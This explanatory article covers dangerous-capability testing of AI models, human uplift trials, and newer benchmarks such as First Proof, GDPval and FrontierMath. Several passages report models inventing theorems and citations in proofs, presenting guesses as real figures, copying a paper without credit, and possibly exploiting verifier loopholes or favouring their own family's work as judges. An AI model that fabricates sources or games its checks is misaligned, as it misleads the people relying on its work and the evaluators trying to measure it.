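In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, which it reserves for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of mass harm. Anthropic hadn't shown that Opus 4 could do this, but said that improving test results meant it could no longer confidently rule it out. OpenAI made a similar choice later that year. In the *ChatGPT agent* system card, it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied its safeguards for that level of risk as a precaution.

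In these decisions, the companies in effect used the exam as a rule-out test. Once AI had passed it, they could no longer use it to rule out the danger, so they acted as if the danger were real. Ho and Berg thought Anthropic's decision was largely justified, even though they didn't think the tests were strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to build such weapons.

This kind of precaution works only once for each level of safeguards. The company then has to decide whether the next model needs the level above, and the old exam can't help with that decision because every leading model passes it. TakeOverBench lists nine models from late 2024 and 2025 that scored higher than GPT-4o, and all nine beat the virologists' 22.1%.

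One alternative is a human uplift trial, which compares people who have a model's help with people who don't. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) found that only one of seven developers, Anthropic, had reported such a trial. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

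The results were hard for outsiders to interpret because Anthropic didn't publish the scoring scale. The internet-only group scored 25%, and Anthropic set its threshold for significant extra risk at five times that baseline. Ho and Berg point out that this would be 125%, which makes sense only if the scale goes above 100%.

Trials can still pick up differences that exams miss. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model beat Opus 4.5 across a set of biology tasks. But in a trial with experts, participants got slightly less help from Opus 4.6 and made slightly more critical errors with it. Two months later, Anthropic found that people who used the newer Claude Mythos Preview in a virology planning trial made far fewer critical errors than those who used Opus 4.6, an average of 4.3 compared with 6.6.

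Anthropic consulted its staff about another risk, that AI might automate AI research itself. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores at which the company's task-based tests could no longer rule out the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. None of the 16 employees surveyed thought the model could do so with the tools available then or soon, but some thought it already could with sufficiently powerful supporting software. In one automated test, an experimental version of such software had more than doubled the model's performance.

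Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards, reacted to the survey with "Yikes". In his post *Claude Opus 4.6*, he agreed with the decision to release the model but argued that the system for making such decisions had broken down. The people surveyed were judging their own employer's model, and a different answer would have brought the company new obligations. Anthropic made the decision depend less on the survey by preparing a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which its rules would have required only if the model had crossed the threshold.

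By September 2026 Anthropic had stopped running many of the older research tasks, because recent models had beaten the best human scores on them. It relied mainly on its researchers' experience with Mythos 5.1 and on internal measures of how fast its research was progressing.

The same shift had happened in biology, where Anthropic already treated its leading models as able to help people with basic training make known weapons. The remaining question was whether Mythos 5.1 could replace the rare specialists needed to develop new ones. Anthropic concluded that it couldn't, and described its automated tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for the decision.

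Much of the evidence came from experts who worked with the model and rated how much it helped, from 0 (no more than textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (as much as a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the three chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but the third rated it 0. With only three raters, it is hard to know whether the third chemist used the model badly or noticed something the others missed.

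Anthropic also ran a defensive exercise in which five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and the other three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists did notice a conflict between resistance genes that was missing from the model's output.

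That kind of omission was important to Anthropic's conclusion. Reviewers also found that the model presented guesses as real figures and got some quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more. Users who knew enough to challenge the model often caught its errors, while others carried them into their plans. A multiple-choice exam measures none of this, because each question already supplies the problem and the solutions to consider.

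### Hacking tests ran out too

In a typical test of hacking ability, the makers hide a piece of text in a vulnerable computer system, and a program checks whether the model has found it. Experts don't need to agree on an answer, so disputed answer keys are much less of a problem than in virology, but the tests still became too easy for the models.

Anthropic said in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 had saturated all its current cybersecurity tests. The model solved nearly 100% of Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, given 30 attempts at each. On CyberGym, where models must reproduce known flaws in real software, it scored 66% with one attempt. That score wouldn't normally count as saturation unless many of the remaining tasks were faulty. Anthropic may have meant that the model already scored too high for CyberGym to provide useful information.

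Anthropic said it could no longer use these benchmarks to track progress. In its own testing it had seen abilities that the benchmarks didn't capture, including some it had expected to appear later. Its safety policy set no formal threshold for hacking, so losing the tests didn't block the release. The company planned to build harder tests and watch more closely for misuse.

David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, reported the same problem. He told Axios that his company's AI agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 his team considered those tests "totally saturated" and "useless" (Constantin, 2026, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*). Slater sells AI-driven security testing, so he has a reason to stress how capable such agents are, but Anthropic's results are consistent with his account.

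US agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking leading models, according to Constantin. Secrecy should keep the tasks out of training data, but they will still stop being a useful test if models become good enough to solve them, as happened with the mostly secret FrontierMath.

A hacking test measures something closer to the ability to do harm than a virology exam does. A model that breaks into a practice system uses the same commands it would use on a real one, while using virology knowledge to do harm also takes laboratory work. But practice systems often lack the alarms and human defenders of a real company, so a high score doesn't establish how dangerous a model is.

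### Whether the exams still help

The case for keeping such exams is strongest for hard questions and weaker models. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) at the research institute RAND, analysed which biology tasks still distinguish between models. Many no longer do, but a group of difficult ones does, and recent models have improved most on difficult tasks that the researchers think are relevant to real-world risk. A total score can hide this because it includes easy questions that every model answers correctly.

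Exams are also easy to repeat and compare. Ho and Berg note that no other common kind of test allows numerical comparisons over time and between companies. Companies' uplift trials differ in tasks, participants and grading, so a result for Claude can't be compared with one for GPT. An exam is also still enough to clear a small or specialised model that scores below the human specialists, which avoids the expense of a trial.

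Harder exams, however, may not restore the ability to rule out dangerous capabilities in the leading models. SecureBio built a successor test in which models carry out computer-based tasks, such as programming a laboratory robot, instead of answering questions. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, every model tested beat the median expert on all three tasks, and on two of them some models already had perfect scores.

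AI Frontiers raises a different objection to ever-higher pass marks. If a company sets its threshold for concern above the scores of today's models, a real virologist would score below it too, and someone with clearly dangerous skills would be classed as harmless. Keeping the threshold at the specialists' average avoids this, but all the leading models exceed that average.

Expert judgement also has limits. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the model but objected that the conclusion depended too much on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts. The reviewers asked for more experts, independent checks and new automated tests, partly because slow human studies may not keep up with new models. They also suspected that one existing test, on designing RNA sequences, had given human participants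 two to ten times the resources it gave the model, in which case the model's score may understate what it can do.

The November 2026 exercise for Mythos 5.2 shows how much now depends on such judgements. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that the model was below the higher threshold, but wanted Anthropic to say what number would have put the model above it. He also doubted that the method would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

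## First Proof and GDPval: tests graded by human judges instead of an answer key

Anthropic turned to expert graders after AI had passed its exams. Two public benchmarks have relied on such graders from the start. In First Proof, mathematicians referee AI-written proofs of research problems. In GDPval, professionals compare an AI's work with another professional's and choose the better one. Neither test relies on an answer key that could be wrong, but people have to read and judge the work of each new system.

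### Problems that mathematicians had solved but not published

First Proof began in February 2026, when eleven mathematicians posted ten problems from their own research online and gave anyone a week to solve them with AI. They had proved all ten but never published the proofs, so an AI system could not have found the answers online. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that AI systems together solved at least six. Public models did worse in the organisers' own trials, where they produced confident proofs of all ten problems but only two held up under expert review, according to The Sociable.

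The organisers did no formal grading in the first round. They found some entries nearly impossible to check, and they couldn't always tell how much of the work humans had done. For the second round, which ran from March to June 2026, they did the testing themselves and recruited referees. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked.

Each contributor supplied an unpublished problem with a proof of at most eight pages, and another specialist refereed the proof. Contributors wrote down in advance how hard they thought the problem was. They agreed not to take work from AI companies until after September and to keep the problem away from AI systems that might store it.

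Gilbert recalls in *First Proof, Second Proof* that there were about 20 candidate problems. The contributors tried theirs on several public models, and the organisers dropped two. A model had reduced one to a known result, and the answer to the other followed quickly from a paper that an AI search had found. The models solved none of the ten problems in the final set. Model filtering like this favoured questions with wrong answer keys in Humanity's Last Exam. It should do less harm here, because a referee reads the AI's argument instead of comparing its answer with the contributor's. If a contributor had submitted a false theorem and a model had disproved it, the referees could have seen that the model was right.

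Even unpublished problems can become too easy for models before a test uses them. Gilbert's problem was in combinatorics, and models had been unable to get past one step. OpenAI announced so many combinatorics results in the months before the test that she expected models to get past it. The organisers put her problem in a separate public set for an informal experiment.

Four systems took the test. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were harnesses, programs that call AI models many times and have them check one another's work. The harnesses were ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, the Moonshot Harness from UCLA, and Momus from Princeton. Each system had 24 hours to write its proofs, with no human help. Errors in OpenAI's service kept ProofCouncil from answering one problem, which left 39 submissions.

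The organisers accepted only systems built on publicly available models, which excluded Google's specialised mathematics system Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). The results therefore apply to systems a mathematician could have bought that month, and the companies' best systems may have been stronger.

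### Two days of refereeing

Thirty referees met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. The organisers gave each system an animal codename, such as Ocelot or Badger, to hide its identity, and sent each submission to two or three specialists in its field. The referees could call a proof essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. When referees asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones, the organisers said that revisions were minor if the referee would trust another specialist's repair of the proof without seeing it.

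An editorial board turned the referees' recommendations into one verdict per submission. The table counts the verdicts that Abouzaid and colleagues list. The first two grades count as a pass.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 of 9 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 |
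| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 of 10 |

Seven of the ten problems had a passing proof from at least one system. Momus's score may understate what it can do, because its developers found signs that timeouts had corrupted part of the run. Castelvecchi ranked the UCLA harness ahead of ChatGPT, but both passed on five problems, and ChatGPT had one more flawless proof. Ten problems are too few to separate systems this close.

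The referees seldom disagreed about whether a proof worked. The published summaries include no submission that one referee would have passed and another failed. The referees did differ over neighbouring grades. For example, one called ProofCouncil's proof for Problem 1 essentially flawless, while another wanted minor revisions because some statements were hard to understand.

A harder case was ProofCouncil's attempt at Problem 8, on matroids, structures that generalise the idea of independent vectors. The proof depended on a "fact" that ProofCouncil attributed to two published papers, but one proves only a special case and the other is unrelated. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof, but concluded that finding one would take substantial work. They debated whether this called for major revisions or rejection, and the editors chose rejection.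 An answer key would not have helped with that decision, because ProofCouncil's answer, that the object in question exists, was correct.

### What a referee can accept

The referees could also give credit for mathematical ideas that weren't in the contributors' own solutions. Problem 5, on an equation with random noise, had taken three mathematicians four to five weeks. ProofCouncil solved it by a different method and proved a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless.

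Problem 3 had no complete answer to compare submissions with. It asks for which values of a probability *p* a certain inequality always holds. The contributors had proved it for values up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and suspected that a full answer might be about as hard as a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years. ProofCouncil missed what the contributors considered their main idea, the link to that conjecture. But it proved the inequality for other values of *p*, including a family that appears to be new, and ruled out nearly all values above one third. The referees passed it as a correct and worthwhile contribution, though it did not fully solve the problem.

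A proof could also pass despite serious faults. Problem 2 was a variation on a theorem that its contributor, Richard Schwartz, had published in 2025, about how short a strip of paper can be and still form a Möbius band. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof. ProofCouncil followed his paper line by line in places, even using the same labels, without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues say a journal would probably have rejected this proof at once. It still passed because the organisers had told referees to rate any correct and comprehensible proof "minor revisions" or better, however bad its citations.

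### Why the proofs were hard to check

Abouzaid told Moskowitz that a main finding of the round was "how hard it is to check these solutions". Lauren Williams, another organiser, called the grading "painful" and "thankless" in Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. Journals typically take six months or more to referee a proof, though most of that time is presumably spent waiting.

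Thirty people working for two days comes to 60 working days, or about a day and a half per submission. Each submission had two or three referees, so each referee had between half and three-quarters of a day to read a proof and write a report. Most contributors had spent far longer finding their own proofs. The pair behind Problem 6 had spent four or five months on it in all.

The AI systems' writing made this reading slow. They tended to explain routine steps in great detail and hurry over the hardest ones, sometimes citing a paper that did not contain the result. On Problem 4, ChatGPT quoted a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove, attributed it to a paper by the problem's author, and deduced the answer from it. The paper contains no such theorem. On Problem 5, ChatGPT cited a real result but claimed it held everywhere. The result holds only "almost everywhere", a technical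 term that allows for exceptions, and those exceptions were the whole difficulty of the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues say a non-expert would have had trouble finding the error.

Referees can agree because they all missed the same mistake, as happened with FrontierMath. This was less of a risk for First Proof, because a lost minus sign makes a numerical answer wrong but often leaves a proof repairable. But nobody can rule out a shared oversight when proofs are written in ordinary mathematical prose instead of Lean.

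### A third round, and systems that came too late for it

By October the best system was close to the top of the scale. First Proof (2026) tested five systems on ten new problems, this time with human proofs of up to 12 pages. Thirty reviewers met for two days at Carnegie Mellon University and scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately instead of giving a single grade, so the scores showed when a proof borrowed without credit.

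ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. MerLean, another harness, solved four, and Anthropic's Siege solved three. Humanize, built on a model whose weights anyone can download, solved none. Every problem was solved by at least one system. The reviewers found adequate citations in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's.

First Proof scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). The organisers introduced negative scores to encourage systems to decline a problem when they had no proof, which also saves referees work. Siege declined five of the ten problems and scored zero on those five.

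First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. ProofCouncil's gain is two only if the answer it failed to deliver in June counts as correct. The organisers thought that answer would probably have been flawless, but no referee saw it. The two rounds also used different problems, so some of the rise could come from an easier set. ProofCouncil's lead over Astra is two problems, and a score of seven out of ten has a standard error of 14 percentage points, or about 1.4 problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), written before the October results, warned that First Proof's problems were few and perhaps too easy for current systems.

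A larger problem set would need more referees, and so does every new system. In *Continual Graph Memory*, a harness called Ansatz attempted the October problems outside the official test, and a language model compared its results with the published answers. The paper cautions that this checked only the final statements, not the proofs. When a problem asks for a proof of a given theorem, as four of the June problems did, the question already gives the final statement. Ansatz's results therefore can't be compared with ProofCouncil's nine, and neither can those of any company that tries the old problems on its own.

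### GDPval: comparing an AI's work with a professional's

GDPval covers office work, where a task rarely has one right answer. OpenAI built it from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy, and OpenAI has published 220 of those tasks. Each task consists of a request, often with files to work from, and the document, spreadsheet or other product that a professional made in response. A typical task took the professional about seven hours. At least three people reviewed each task before OpenAI accepted it.

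To grade a model, another professional from the same occupation reads the request and the files, then ranks two or more pieces of work without knowing who made them. The score is the model's win rate against the professional. In the first results, from 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest of the seven models tested. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Among OpenAI's own models, the win rate rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5.

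The blinding was imperfect. OpenAI's models used many dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name, so a grader who knew these habits could guess which work came from an AI.

Appearance also affected the results. GPT-5 lost mainly because of its formatting, and more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. OpenAI then gave it a long instruction to convert its pages to images and check them before submitting the work. The squares disappeared, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. A client would care about black squares, so graders were right to penalise them. But the win rate alone doesn't show whether a gain came from better formatting or from better accounting or legal work.

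### How often the graders agree

Agreement between professionals who judged the same work averaged 70.8%. Patwardhan and colleagues score each judgement 1 if the grader prefers the AI's work, 0 if the grader prefers the professional's, and ½ for a tie. Agreement between two graders is one minus the difference between their scores, averaged over all pairs. Two people tossing coins would average 50%, so 70.8% is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

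OpenAI also trained an automatic grader based on GPT-5. It agreed with the professionals 65.7% of the time, which looks nearly as good as a human grader, but it agreed with them less often on work by OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues note that models often favour their own work, and they still recommend human graders.

Agreement was highest for the weakest models, partly because their work is easy to tell from a professional's, and partly because graders often agree by chance when one side usually wins. If two graders ignore the work and each independently pick the AI's at random with probability *p*, with no ties, they agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This is 78% for a model that wins 12.5% of the time, as GPT-4o did, and 50% for one that wins half the time. High agreement about a weak model is therefore poor evidence that the graders judge well, and agreement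 tends to fall as models approach the professionals' level.

Some of this disagreement averages out. OpenAI had each model do each of the 220 tasks three times and collected three judgements of each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. But a win rate near 50% can still have a standard error of up to 3.4 points because of the choice of tasks. If two good models' win rates differ by two or three points, these results can't show which does better work.

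The comparisons are also slow. Graders took 109 minutes on average the first time they judged a task. At that rate, grading one model would take about 3,600 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work for one person. Later comparisons of the same task probably went faster, so the true figure should be lower.

OpenAI asked other professionals to regrade tasks GPT-5 had lost. In 23% of these ratings, the new grader preferred the AI's work. About 29% rated it bad or worse, including about 3% that rated it "catastrophic" for errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. The most common rating was that the AI's work was usable but the professional's was better. A win rate counts a slightly duller report and a dangerous mistake as one loss each, although an employer would treat them differently.

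### Artificial Analysis's ratings

Artificial Analysis tests far more models than human graders could keep up with, so its version, GDPval-AA, uses AI judges. The models work on the 220 public tasks with a command line and a web browser, as Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* explains. A judge then compares two unlabelled pieces of work on the same task, and the results feed into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. In the standard version, a competitor rated *d* points above another should win with probability

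1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance, and a lead of 400 points gives the stronger side 91%.

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) set human performance at 1000 and brought in a rotating panel of leading models as judges. Claude Fable 5 scored 1818, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1638 and GPT-5.5 scored 1531. By the standard Elo formula, the judges should prefer Fable 5's work to the professional's about 99% of the time, Opus 4.8's 97.5% of the time and GPT-5.5's 95.5% of the time. Eight months earlier, the best model had nearly matched professionals.

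The models had improved, but the judges had changed too. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, criticised the new version for its AI judges and its unclear human rating, according to Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026). Arithmetic gives some support to his doubt about the judges. If a model wins 99% of comparisons, any two judges must agree at least 98% of the time, but OpenAI's professionals agreed 71% of the time. Either Fable 5's work is so much better that professionals would stop disagreeing about it, or AI judges share a preference that professionals don't, or both. A few hundred human comparisons would show how much each contributes.

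Elo ratings also assume that a single number can describe how good each competitor is. If Fable 5 usually beats Opus 4.8, and Opus 4.8 nearly always beats the professional, the formula predicts that Fable 5 beats the professional even more often. That prediction could be wrong if, for example, Fable 5 beats other models because of its polished slides but loses to professionals who know what a particular client wants.

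By November, Artificial Analysis had moved GDPval-AA out of its Intelligence Index, where it had carried the most weight in June, and no longer used the human professional as the reference point for ratings. It instead fixed the scale by giving an AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a rating of 1600. Changing the reference point does not affect comparisons between models, because adding the same number to every rating leaves the predicted win rates unchanged. But readers can no longer tell from a rating how far a model is above or below a person.

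The index now gives more weight to a test called AA-Briefcase, which combines comparisons of analysis and presentation with pass-or-fail checks on the content. Artificial Analysis uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as judges, to reduce the advantage a model might get from a judge of its own family. The pass-or-fail checks catch some, but not all, of what the comparisons miss. The judge for these checks sees the finished work but not the sources it cites, and has instructions not to fail a check just because it can't open a source. An invented figure with a neat citation could therefore pass unless the check itself contains the right figure.

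### What it means to prefer the AI's work

On a test with an answer key, a model that knows more than the key's author loses marks when it correctly disagrees with the key. GDPval's judges compare the model's work with a professional's, so they can rate the model above the professional who did the task, which is impossible on GPQA or Humanity's Last Exam. Patwardhan and colleagues say their measure has no "upper limit" for this reason.

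However, a win rate against the same professional cannot exceed 100%. If Fable 5 wins 99.1% of the time and Opus 4.8 wins 97.5%, their results differ by three or four of the 220 tasks. Compared directly with Opus 4.8, Fable 5 should win 74% of the time by the same formula, a difference that is much easier to detect. Patwardhan and colleagues foresaw this problem and suggested replacing the professional's work with that of stronger models. The test can then keep ranking AI systems, but it will measure only which AI's work the judges prefer.

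First Proof's referees apply a fixed standard, so they don't need a human proof of similar quality for comparison. Everything that makes a proof right or wrong is on the page or in the papers it cites, and a specialist with enough time can check every step, even in an argument they would never have found. But the highest grade the referees can give for correctness is "essentially flawless". The new proof that impressed them on Problem 5 earned the same grade as a counterexample on Problem 7, which the contributors had found in a few hours.

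Much of what matters in office work can't be judged from the document alone. A retail executive who worked on GDPval mentioned revenue forecasts among its tasks. A grader can check a forecast's arithmetic and whether its assumptions sound reasonable, but nobody will know how good the forecast was until the year is over. If an AI predicts an unusual fall in sales and the professional predicts steady growth, a sensible grader may well prefer the professional's forecast even if the AI is right. A grader can also prefer an AI's bad forecast because the AI argues for it fluently.

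GDPval's requests also include most of what a model would otherwise have to work out about the problem. When OpenAI cut them to 42% of their original length, leaving out hints about where to find data and how to approach the task, GPT-5 did worse. A high win rate on the full versions is weak evidence of whether a model would notice that a client had asked for the wrong thing.

Adding graders reduces the effect of individual taste, but not of a preference or blind spot that the whole profession shares. OpenAI could check the graders' choice between two forecasts by keeping both and seeing which was closer. This is harder for a legal opinion or a care plan, because the outcome may take years and only one of the two versions will ever be used.

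## Unsolved problems as test questions

First Proof's contributors had already solved their own problems, and its referees had to read every proof. Other mathematics tests use problems that nobody has solved. A computer checks each response by a method that doesn't need a known answer, which removes most of the reading.

Unsolved problems have no answer key that could contain errors and no existing solution that a model could have memorised. A correct response is also useful in itself, because it answers a question mathematicians wanted settled. Checking responses is hard, though, because nobody knows what a correct one looks like. HorizonMath and FrontierMath: Open Problems use programs to check a concrete object, such as a grid of numbers. FrontierMath Erdős requires a complete proof written in Lean.

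### Objects that are hard to find and easy to check

A Hadamard matrix of order 668 is a grid with 668 rows and 668 columns, filled with 1s and −1s so that any two rows agree in exactly half their places. For about twenty years, 668 was the smallest size for which mathematicians expected such a grid to exist but had never found one. The number of ways to fill the grid has more than 134,000 digits, so nobody can try them all. But a computer can check a proposed grid in a few seconds at most by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

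HorizonMath collects problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*). AI agents with web search drew up a long list of candidates from the research literature, and human experts cut it down. The current version has 113 problems, up from 101 in an earlier one. Ten of the 113 have known solutions and are used for calibration.

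Some of the problems ask for an object with certain properties, and others for an object that beats the best published record. Most ask for an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can so far only calculate as a decimal. For example, a 2024 paper had arrived at an integral worth about 1.77425 without finding a formula for it. GPT-5.4 Pro proposed

Γ(1/4)² / (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² / √π,

where Γ is a standard function that extends factorials to fractions. This agrees with the integral to 140 digits, and HorizonMath normally requires 20.

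A 20-digit match is evidence for a formula, not proof, and the evidence is stronger when the formula is short. A short formula has almost no chance of matching by accident. But a model that may add or subtract five constants, each multiplied by any six-digit whole number, has more than 10³⁰ combinations to choose from, and some of them will match almost any number to 20 places. HorizonMath therefore shows the model at most five significant figures of the target and forbids formulas fitted to the decimal value. It also forbids answers that only calculate the integral numerically.

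A language model enforces these rules, and much of the score depends on its judgments. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 10 of the 113 problems when run in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Another 50 of its answers matched the numbers but broke the rules, and counting them would have raised its score from 9% to 53%. Spotting an integration routine in a few lines of code is easier than grading an essay, so this judge is probably more reliable than most language-model judges. Wang and colleagues still expect it to miss some loopholes and reject some legitimate formulas.

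GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort had the best result, solving 13 problems. Seven were calibration problems, and the other six were among the 103 open ones, including the three that GPT-5.4 Pro had solved. Specialists confirmed all six solutions. The Anthropic, Google and open-weight models in the comparison solved none of the open problems, but the Anthropic and Google models were older than GPT-5.6 Sol.

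### What goes wrong with the checking programs

Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems is separate from the mostly secret FrontierMath tiers. Working mathematicians proposed its 50 problems, and an editorial board of mathematicians Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik decided which were interesting enough to include. Each problem has its own verifier. According to a call for problems on the mathematics site 3Blue1Brown, the contributor writes the verifier and its test cases along with the question and its history. Epoch tests each verifier on similar problems with known solutions.

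Most open problems don't fit this format, because they ask for a proof that something is always true. Romik gives the Riemann hypothesis as an example in his commentary for Epoch AI. According to the hypothesis, all the interesting points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line. A disproof could consist of one zero off the line, which a program can check, but a proof wouldn't qualify because it has no such object to check. The benchmark therefore favours counterexamples and rare objects, and Epoch concedes that AI may be especially good at finding them.

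Passing the check doesn't always prove that the model has solved the problem. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that some verifiers look only for strong numerical evidence. If a model produced a supposedly fast general method for factoring large numbers, for example, a verifier could time it on particular numbers but couldn't confirm that it always works.

Verifiers can also fail to recognise correct solutions reliably enough, which led Epoch AI to withdraw two problems in July 2026. One was to find a surface with an unusually large number of singularities, which are points where a surface isn't smooth. A month earlier, Epoch had changed the problem's wording because the verifier couldn't handle one of the methods the problem described. The other was to find an algorithm that decides whether a knot can be undone by letting the string pass through itself once, but a program can test such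 an algorithm only on particular knots.

Some of the problems probably have no solution that a verifier could accept. For example, one HorizonMath problem asks for three Latin squares of order 10 that are all orthogonal to one another. A Latin square of order 10 is a 10-by-10 grid in which each digit appears once in every row and every column. Two such squares are orthogonal if laying one over the other produces each of the 100 possible pairs of digits exactly once. Nobody knows whether three such squares exist. If they don't, no model can solve the problem as set, and a model that proved they don't exist would get no marks.

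Epoch estimates, based on what it calls "very rough guesses", that 10% to 40% of the problems are unsolvable. In a set of 50, that is 5 to 20 problems. It later removed an algebra problem that asked for a counterexample, because it was no longer confident that one small enough to check existed. The highest achievable score is therefore unknown, and Litt expects that nobody will be able to tell when models have reached it. Epoch doesn't publish a percentage score for each model anyway, and it retires each problem once somebody has solved it.

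Unlike an answer key, a verifier can be shared without giving the answer away. OpenAI has bought access to Epoch's verifiers and was the only buyer as of the benchmark's July launch. A company can run a sound verifier as often as it likes and will pass only by solving the problem, but repeated attempts are a good way to find a loophole if there is one. Litt warns that some of the verifiers may have loopholes and says that human review "will still be essential".

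### The first solved problems

In March 2026, Epoch AI removed from its benchmark the problem with the earliest AI solution in its changelog, after deciding that no solution to it would be publishable in its own right. It left the problem's page online, with the AI's solution and an account of how people had developed that solution further. In July it also removed a problem on hypergraphs because, in hindsight, the problem wasn't notable enough.

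Both removals may have been right, but removing a problem after AI has solved it can hide progress. A solution is often the first good evidence of how hard a problem was, and Bloom points out that mathematicians have often misjudged a problem's difficulty until someone found a short proof. If the organisers assume every problem AI solves was easy, no AI will ever appear to solve a hard one. Epoch tried to limit this by choosing the lower category whenever it was unsure how important a problem was.

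AI had solved three of the problems by the end of July, according to Epoch AI. In August a researcher at Anthropic reported a Hadamard matrix of order 668 that three people had found working with Claude. Epoch marked the problem as solved by AI but said it would change this if the people turned out to have supplied important mathematical ideas.

Another August solution was harder to classify. Humans had used AI to settle whether the 10,200,960 symmetries of the Mathieu group M23 are exactly the symmetries of the roots of some polynomial with rational coefficients. Verifying a polynomial doesn't show who found it, and one of the humans said it would probably be impossible to separate their contribution from the AI's. Epoch credited the humans. In September it added a "human + AI" label for problems that people probably wouldn't have solved without AI, and it now suggests counting those as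 AI solutions when the only categories are human and AI.

### Sixty-eight conjectures from Paul Erdős

Paul Erdős, a prolific twentieth-century mathematician, was famous for posing problems. Bloom runs a website that lists 1,217 of them, of which 652 were still open in August 2026. By then, AI companies and hobbyists had been working through the list for more than a year, and the number of problems solved had become an informal measure of AI's mathematical ability.

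Bloom had criticised this use of his list. The problems vary enormously in difficulty, and many that AI had solved were obscure problems that mathematicians had forgotten until the website drew attention to them. The solutions often used well-known methods with small changes. Exceptions include the unit distance problem, a famous geometry question that an OpenAI model settled in May 2026.

For FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released in September 2026, Bloom chose the 68 open conjectures he considered hardest and most interesting. Each had to be a problem whose solution would be good enough for a high-level journal if a human had found it. He estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality before then, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

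He calls the choice "a very personal and subjective judgement". Seven of the problems are about one of his favourite topics, Sidon sets, in which all sums of two members are different. A single new insight could settle all seven, though he thinks this unlikely. Three of the 68 conjectures come from one question about how many colours it takes to paint the plane so that no two points one unit apart share a colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, and each possibility is a separate conjecture. Proving one would disprove the other two, so one discovery could be worth three marks.

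Each conjecture is a statement in Lean, and a model has to prove either the statement or its negation. A model can therefore solve a false conjecture by disproving it, whereas it could never complete a search for Latin squares that don't exist. Only a conjecture that can't be proved or refuted from Lean's axioms would be unsolvable. Fifty of the statements came from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. An AI system wrote the other 18, and Bloom checked that each one meant the same as the original problem.

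### How Lean checks a submission

A model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but it can use Lean, Mathlib (Lean's shared library of definitions and proven theorems), computer algebra software, and 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

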